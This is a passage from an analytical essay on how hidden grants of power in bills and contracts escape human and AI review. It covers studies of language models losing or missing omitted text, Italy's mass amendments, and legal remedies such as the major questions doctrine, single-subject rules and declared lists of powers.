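Models also damage long texts when they edit them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) had models edit documents repeatedly and scored how well they preserved the content. GPT 5.4's score on 10,000-token documents had fallen to 59.9% after 20 rounds, and its scores on shorter documents were higher. A bill that goes through 20 rounds of AI revision could lose a safeguard that nobody asked the model to change.

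Models have trouble detecting such a loss. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked which lines were missing. The best average F1 score was 71%, and no model exceeded 40% on software changes, the domain closest to a legal amendment. When the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored at least 86%. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single missing sentence is probably even harder to find. Fu and colleagues suspect that a missing line leaves nothing for the mechanism these models use to connect words to connect to.

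Putting a marker in each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. An office with an earlier version of a bill can easily add these markers, because a comparison text marks every deletion. It should run the comparison first and give the model the marked text, instead of asking it to find the differences.

Often there is no earlier version to compare, so the reviewer has to notice that a new clause lacks an appeal or an end date. Fox and colleagues studied a similar task, in which AI judges compared medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. They gave each judge a correct note and a flawed one and measured how often it rated the flawed one lower, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight versions of the judge, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

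The judge caught more omissions when its prompt had it list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct notes, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best of the eight ordinary versions that gave scores. A reviewer of the Director bill could similarly list the safeguards that a power to designate people would normally have, such as grounds, approval, appeal and an end date, and ask about each by name. The method failed when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note. In a bill, a heading that still referred to "approved designations" could likewise lead a model to conclude that the approval requirement was in force.

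### Text that arrives hours before the vote

All of these methods take time, and whoever controls the timetable can withhold it. If leaders publish a package of 20,000 clauses at 6 a.m. and hold the vote at 6 p.m., an AI reviewer may finish its first pass early that morning. Checking the clauses it flags would still take 202 lawyer hours, so 17 lawyers would have to start immediately and work for twelve hours without a break.

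Late changes can also invalidate a review that began on time. The 2025 defence bill had 1,008 pages when it left committee. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments, and the bill had 1,484 pages when the House passed it. A reviewer can't read only the extra 476 pages, because one new definition can change the effect of clauses already cleared. AI speeds up drafting as well as review, so a sponsor who once needed a week to rework a bill may be able to do it the night before a vote.

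### Eighty-two million amendments

Legislators can use the volume of text as a tactic, and one Italian senator did so with software long before modern chatbots. In 2015 Prime Minister Matteo Renzi wanted to replace the Senate with a weaker chamber of regional representatives. Roberto Calderoli, a leader of the opposition Northern League and a vice-president of the Senate, submitted 82,730,460 amendments. He was "pretty sure I've beaten all the records", he said in The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015). The news site Blitz Quotidiano explained that his programs varied sentences by moving a comma or swapping in a synonym. In Calderoli's example, "pear" became "fruit" and then "vegetable". Reading one amendment a second without stopping would have taken more than two and a half years.

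An earlier batch of 513,449 amendments had already strained the Senate. Its staff set up a task force to catalogue them by computer, partly because printing them could have cost almost €1 million, according to FIRSTonline's *Riforma Senato stampare tutti gli emendamenti costerebbe un milione*. Calderoli withdrew about 10 million of the later batch, Adnkronos reported. The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, then threw out the rest of the mass without considering the merits. He argued that examining so many would set a precedent for blocking parliament's work, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Senato Grasso taglia i 75 milioni di emendamenti Lega*. The Senate still had 383,500 amendments left after his decision.

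Calderoli wanted to delay the reform, not to hide anything in it. Grasso could reject the amendments unread because they came from an opponent and mostly repeated one another. A legislature can't reject a long bill unread if it intends to pass it. Producing millions of near-identical amendments could also hide a real change. In a tax law, replacing "pear" with "fruit" would change who pays, and reviewers could easily miss it in the five-millionth variant. A modern model could write amendments that differ in substance. Software couldn't group these as copies, and a presiding officer would find it harder to dismiss them together.

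### Could cheap AI reading solve the problem?

An obvious reply is that machines can read as much text as they write. If checking a clause costs one cent, five passes over the 20,000 clauses cost $1,000. Suppose each pass has the same error rates as before and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the other passes. If the office keeps only the clauses that at least three passes flag, it will on average find 4.96 of the five grants and have fewer than two false alarms. A lawyer could check those clauses in about three hours.

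The calculation depends almost entirely on the mistakes being unrelated. If the model misses the same grant and flags the same 400 harmless clauses every time, five passes give the same result as one and cost five times as much. The evidence suggests that a model often gives the same answer again. Fox and colleagues' judges gave the same verdict on the same note in 93.2% of repeated runs. Asking eight times instead of once raised the best version's score on omissions only from about 0.59 to 0.63. Arbel and Hoffman's models missed the same contract term in all 84 runs.

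Cheap reading can therefore succeed only if the passes fail in different ways. Using different models might help, although they can share blind spots. Asking different questions might also help, such as having one pass look for missing appeals and another read the text from a particular victim's point of view. The office would have to test the combined system on planted grants. The combined false-positive rate would also have to be tiny. With five grants and 90% recall, at least half the flags would be real only if the system raised no more than one false alarm per 4,400 or so sound clauses.

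The passes would also have to examine combinations of provisions, and checking every combination soon becomes too expensive. The 100 bills contain about 2 million pairs of provisions within the same bill. Checking each pair once would cost $20,000 and, at a 2% false-alarm rate, produce about 40,000 false alarms. Groups of four, like the one in the Director bill, number about 6.5 billion and would cost $65 million to check. Cheaper models would reduce the cost but not the number of false alarms. The software would have to use definitions, cross-references and repeals to find the few combinations that matter, and it would need the final text early enough for someone to act on the results.

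Cheap AI review also helps drafters conceal a power, because they can keep rewording it until no public model flags it. An office that announces which model and prompts it uses makes this easy, so it would do better to keep some of its prompts private and change them from one bill to the next.

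## Can the law limit the damage from a grant nobody noticed?

Courts can sometimes narrow or cancel a power that every reviewer missed. They are most likely to do so when an official claims a large power from vague words, and least likely when the words are clear but nobody read them. A concealed grant is therefore more likely to survive in court if it is hidden by its placement in the text rather than by vague wording. The same rules apply whether a person or a model wrote the text, though no court appears to have ruled on a concealed grant that an AI system drafted.

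### Elephants in mouseholes

The best-known American rule against hidden grants comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001). The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Industry groups argued that these words let the agency consider the cost of compliance. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, replied that Congress would have said so clearly, because other sections of the Act expressly mentioned costs and most of the scheme depended on this one. Congress does not change the basics of a scheme in vague terms or minor provisions, he wrote: "it does not, one might say, hide elephants in mouseholes".

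This description of Congress is too generous, as the 2004 paragraph on tax returns showed. It works better as a presumption that gives drafters a reason to put large powers where people will see them. But judges disagree about which powers count as large. Scalia (2014) was writing in dissent when he argued that the single word "significantly" could not let the EPA divide up pollution cuts according to cost.

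The newspaper's lawyers would argue that the Director bill hides an elephant in mouseholes, because it grants a power over everybody through a definition and a paragraph in a schedule. An American court might agree, and read "any other person whom the Director designates" as covering only businesses similar to a network. But "any other person" is much less vague than "requisite", and the repeal in Schedule 5 names exactly what it removes. The newspaper could also rely on the First Amendment, which a statute can't override, but people living downstream of the Director's favoured chemical company would have no comparable protection.

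### The tariff case

The major questions doctrine is a related rule, under which courts hesitate to read unclear wording as granting a power of vast economic and political significance. Its largest test so far was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 law lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during an emergency. In 2025 President Trump used that law to impose tariffs on nearly all imports. He raised one rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% and then to 125% within about a week.

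In February 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that the law did not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the president's claim rested on "two words separated by 16 others". The law listed nine things the president could do, and raising revenue wasn't one of them. When Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and usually adds limits, such as a 15% cap and a 150-day limit. No president had found a tariff power in this law in almost 50 years. The Court doubted that Congress "hid a delegation of its birth-right power to tax" in an everyday word like "regulate".

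Only three of the six justices relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three, led by Elena Kagan, reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. Troutner (2026), in *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, found a different version of the doctrine in each of the case's seven opinions. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concluded that the doctrine may matter less in future. Its role in foreign affairs is also unsettled, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs* (2026). Lower courts still use the doctrine. Troutner mentions a federal court in Pennsylvania that applied it to a policy of detaining undocumented immigrants without bond hearings.

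Most concealed grants are probably too small for the doctrine to apply. Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* counts at least five justices who would apply it, if at all, only to a power that is unheralded, transforms the official's role, and has great economic and political significance. A utilities agency that regulates newspapers would meet the first two conditions and perhaps the third, but a waste water exemption for one chemical company would fall far short. The doctrine is also better suited to old laws. The Director bill would be new, so a court couldn't point to 50 years in which no Director had claimed the power.

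### Clear words that nobody read

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* and made it harder for an agency to find a power in an ambiguity, because judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. But if the best reading is that Congress gave the agency discretion, the court must respect that choice, decide how far the discretion extends and check that the agency used it rationally. One of the Court's examples of such a grant was a labour law that exempts certain home care workers, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". That definition contains a power, as clause 2 of the Director bill does.

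Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, read this part of the decision as calling for more restrained review. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation described an early example. In September 2025, a federal appeals court upheld a penalty of nearly $47 million against the phone company Verizon after finding that the statute gave the regulator some discretion.

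The Director would still have to explain why the safety of electricity and water networks required designating a newspaper. That would be awkward but perhaps possible, since newspapers warn the public about power cuts and contaminated water.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (Barczewski, 2024) suggests that Congress might respond to *Loper Bright* with more express delegations. If it does, reviewers will find those powers more easily, but any they miss will be harder to challenge.

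A drafter can also limit the grounds for a challenge. A 1996 law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security "waive all legal requirements" to speed up the building of border barriers, and allows lawsuits over these waivers only if they allege a violation of the Constitution. In 2026 a river guide and two non-profit groups challenged waivers in the Big Bend area of Texas, partly under the major questions doctrine, and a judge halted construction. The U.S. Supreme Court suspended the judge's order on 9 November in *Mullin v. Friends of the Ruidosa Church* (2026), explaining that a major questions argument is about what a statute means, so it isn't a constitutional claim. The decision is provisional, but the Court thought the government "exceedingly likely" to win on this point. A similar sentence in the Director bill could prevent the newspaper from basing its challenge on the bill's wording and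 leave it with only constitutional arguments.

### How British courts read general words

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can read a power in it narrowly and cancel regulations that go beyond it. Administrative Law Matters' *The Basics of Judicial Review of Secondary Legislation* (2016) describes an attempt by the Lord Chancellor, the justice minister, to add a residence test for legal aid by secondary legislation. The parent Act let him vary or omit the services that legal aid covered, but the Supreme Court held that this did not let him exclude people because of where they lived. The judgment, *The Public Law Project, Regina (on The Application of) v Lord Chancellor*, quotes a textbook for the principle that the more general the wording of a Henry VIII power, the more likely it is that the legislature never contemplated a use the words literally allow.

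An earlier ruling comes even closer to a rule against concealed grants. In *Simms* (1999), a case about prisoners' access to journalists, Lord Hoffmann said that general words cannot override fundamental rights, because their full implications "may have passed unnoticed in the democratic process". Parliament can still override a right, but it has to do so openly and accept the political consequences.

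The newspaper would have a good case in Britain. "Any other person" is very general, the standard threatens the newspaper's sources, and courts require officials to use a power for the purposes of the Act that grants it. The chemical company's exemption would be harder to challenge, because waste water is at least connected with water networks and Schedule 3 expressly lets a standard override the pollution statute.

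### Damage before a ruling

A government can use a doubtful power for a long time before a court stops it. In June 2023 the British Home Secretary made regulations that changed the meaning of "serious disruption", the threshold at which police can impose conditions on protests. Parliament had already rejected the change when the government proposed it in a bill, according to *Protest rights* by the civil rights group Liberty. Liberty challenged the regulations in court and won in May 2024. The government appealed and lost on 2 May 2025, almost two years after the regulations were made (*Liberty v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2025). Public Law Project's *Court of Appeal dismisses Government's appeal over anti-protest laws* reports that the court agreed a minister could not redefine "serious" as "more than minor".

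The American tariffs lasted about a year. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*, puts the refunds owed to more than 330,000 importers at $166 billion. The government had repaid more than $115 billion by August 2026, but thousands of importers, many of them small businesses, were still waiting in November. The administration argued that only importers who sued should get refunds.

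A government can return money with interest, but if the newspaper hands over its call logs while the case continues, a later victory won't make its sources anonymous again. The newspaper could ask a judge to suspend the standard in the meantime, but a higher court might lift the suspension, as happened in Big Bend. A victory might also protect only the newspaper that sued. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*, the administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether federal judges can set aside an agency's rule for everyone.

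### Should judges correct the legislature's mistake?

The case for reading grants of power narrowly depends partly on the president's veto. If a court wrongly denies the president a power, Congress can grant it by ordinary legislation, which the president will sign. But if the court wrongly recognises the power, the president can veto a repeal and keep the power with the support of just over a third of either chamber. Roberts made this point about the tariffs, which Congress could have stopped only with a veto-proof majority.

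But judges may also cancel powers that legislators knowingly granted. Kagan wrote in the tariff case that the Court had used the major questions doctrine to "negate expansive delegations Congress had approved", according to Crowell & Moring's *Major Questions, Major Drama*. One of her examples was a 2023 decision on a law that let the education secretary "waive or modify" student loan rules in an emergency. The Court held that these words did not allow the secretary to cancel $430 billion of debt, but Kagan thought they did. If a court wrongly cancels a power, a divided Congress may be unable to pass a clearer law, so the mistake can also last for years.

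Both sides have trouble applying their principles consistently. Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that Kagan and her colleagues had read broad laws generously in earlier cases but read the one in the tariff case narrowly. The three dissenters in that case had joined earlier decisions that used the doctrine against the Biden administration. An official may therefore have to guess who will hear a case to know whether a power is valid.

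The veto argument is persuasive when the wording is vague, because the judge has to choose between two readings anyway. It is weaker when the wording is clear, as in the Schedule 5 repeal. To cancel that repeal, a judge would have to decide that the legislators had not noticed it, and some of them might testify that they had.

### One subject, with an honest title

More than 40 American state constitutions limit a bill to one subject, and most of these also require its title to state the subject. The title rule goes back to 1795, when Georgia's legislature sold a vast area of western land to speculators, many of whom had bribed legislators. The Act's title concealed the sale by suggesting that the Act was about paying state troops, so Georgia's 1798 constitution prohibited laws from containing anything that differed from their titles.

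These rules can defeat a rider. In 1997 Minnesota's legislature put a wage rule for school construction into a large tax bill, and the state's Supreme Court removed it in 2000. The remedy can also be clumsy. In 2013 Oklahoma's Supreme Court struck down a whole package of 2009 lawsuit reforms because it covered too many subjects, so the legislature passed the reforms again as separate bills in a special session.

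Courts usually define "subject" broadly, since otherwise they would strike down hundreds of ordinary laws. This leaves them a lot of discretion. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen studied rulings on ballot measures in *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010) and found that judges' political leanings affected their votes, especially in states that enforced the rule strictly.

All four provisions of the Director bill are connected in some way to network safety, so the bill would probably pass a single-subject test. The repeal might fail the title rule, because nobody could tell from a title about electricity and water that the Director may now designate land near a reservoir without a vote. Congress is subject to neither rule, which is why section 222 could be part of a spending bill.

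### Expiry and repeal

An expiry date can limit the damage from a concealed grant only if it applies automatically to every power in the Act, because nobody would put one on a power they hadn't noticed. If all the powers in the Director bill ended after five years, the Director would have to ask for them again, and by then the newspaper would know what they allowed. The Act should also say whether existing standards expire with the powers. If they don't, the newspaper would have to keep its call logs for ever, even though the power used to require them had ended.

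Legislatures often renew expiring powers. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The renewal bill also contained the clause on interim US attorneys, so an expiry date meant to limit some powers created an opportunity to hide another.

An expiry date limits a power even less if the holder can extend it. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them. As Roberts noted in the tariff case, dozens of those declared under the 1977 law are still in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

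Repeal worked in 2007 for the interim US attorneys clause, but a president can veto it. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress could not override him. Repeal also usually leaves past uses of the power in place unless the new law says otherwise.

### Remedies in contract law

Contract law starts from the harsher rule that people are bound by what they sign, whether or not they read it. In an English case of 1934, café owner Harriet L'Estrange bought a cigarette machine that didn't work. The order form she had signed excluded the seller's liability in small print, and the court held her to it. The rule gives people a reason to read and lets each side rely on the other's signature, but it also rewards anyone who can write a contract too long to read.

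Courts may interpret an unclear term against the party who drafted it. This wouldn't help a customer whose supplier "may change these terms by posting new terms on its website", because that clause is clear. Large commercial contracts often state that neither side counts as the drafter. If an AI system wrote the term, a court would presumably treat whoever proposed it as the drafter. If both sides use the same contract-writing service, there may be no party to interpret the term against.

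Consumers have better protection in Europe. Under EU law since 1993, and under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it is contrary to good faith and causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights. Both laws list terms that may be unfair, including those that let a business change the contract without a valid reason stated in the contract, so the supplier's clause would probably fail. J.Crew's lenders could not have used such a law because they were not consumers.

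An unenforceable term can still influence people who don't know it is unenforceable. Meirav Furth-Matzkin, in *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2017), examined 70 residential leases from the Boston area and found that landlords often included terms the law would not enforce. Tenants who believe such terms are enforceable are unlikely to sue.

A court can also correct a contract when one side knew that the other was mistaken about what it contained. In *Thomas Bates v Wyndham's* (1981), a landlord renewing a lease left out the clause that sent rent disputes to arbitration. The tenant's representative noticed and said nothing, and the English Court of Appeal put the clause back. Dayton-Hudson got similar relief from John Hand's retyped release. This remedy depends on evidence of what the silent party knew and what the other believed the contract contained. If nobody had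 thought about the clause, a court would have no earlier understanding to restore.

Proving knowledge is harder when software makes the contract. In 2017 a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange caused trading programs to deal at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020 that the trader who gained from them had not known of the mistake, based on what the programmer knew between writing the program and the time of the trades. Those programs followed fixed rules, but a language model can add a clause that neither its developer nor its user expected, so a court might find that nobody knew about it.

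### A declared list of powers

Under a stronger rule, no power would take effect unless it appeared in a list at the front of the text. The list would also have to include any limit the text removes from an existing power. No legislature appears to have adopted this rule in full, so applying it to the Director bill here is only an illustration.

| Provision | Entry the list would need | Result if the entry is missing |
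|---|---|---|
| Clause 2 | The Director may make any person an operator | Only businesses that run networks are operators |
| Clause 41 | The Director may issue standards that operators must obey | The Director's standards bind nobody |
| Schedule 3, paragraph 9 | The Director's standards override other Acts | Other Acts prevail over the standards |
| Schedule 5 | The legislature no longer approves the Director's designations under any Act | The approval requirement stays in force |

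A legislator could read these four entries in under a minute. The Director's allies would lose any part of the scheme they didn't announce.

Several existing rules resemble this one. Under Oregon's constitution, any part of an Act is void if it deals with a subject that is not in the title. Germany's Basic Law requires a statute that restricts certain basic rights to name the article that protects each one, and a statute that fails to do so can be void. An article of the EU's 2016 data protection regulation lists by number the two provisions under which the European Commission can adopt delegated acts. It also states how long the powers last and lets either the Parliament or the Council revoke them. But it covers only one type of power and does not say what happens if the list is incomplete. US House rules require a list of earmarks (spending items for particular recipients) or a statement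 that there are none. Members can object because the list is missing, but not because it is incomplete.

English contract law has a similar rule for unusually harsh terms. In the 1980s a photo library charged an advertising agency £3,783.50 for returning 47 transparencies about two weeks late. The charge was set in the printed conditions on the delivery note, which the agency had not read. The Court of Appeal allowed the library only a reasonable fee, because it had not done enough to draw the agency's attention to the term.

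The main cost of a declared list would be litigation over omissions. Suppose a bill grants 40 powers and the drafter has a 2% chance of forgetting each one. The chance of at least one omission is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55.

More than half of such bills would lose a power by accident. If a bill's list left out the power to close a contaminated reservoir, the owner could refuse to close it. Companies would search every list for mistakes, because one omission could free them from an expensive duty. Small drafting errors already lead to major lawsuits. Sanders and Schneier recall that a mistake in four words almost brought down the Affordable Care Act in 2015. Losing the Act would have put health care for more than 7 million Americans at risk.

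Drafters would protect themselves by listing every power, even the power to choose the colour of a form, and a list of 600 entries would be no easier to read than a schedule. An entry could also be accurate but unhelpful. For example, "The Director may issue technical standards for operators" correctly describes clause 41 but does not show who can become an operator. Germany's experience suggests that both courts and drafters would weaken the rule. Its Constitutional Court has exempted many rights and restrictions from the requirement to avoid hampering the legislature, and drafters often comply with a stock sentence near the end of the law.

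A legislature could reduce these problems by requiring entries only for powers that affect people outside government or override other Acts. It could also let an undeclared power take effect for six months and then lapse unless the legislature adds it to the list. An honest drafter would have time to correct a mistake, and the reservoir would close. But the Director would also have six months to collect the newspaper's call logs.
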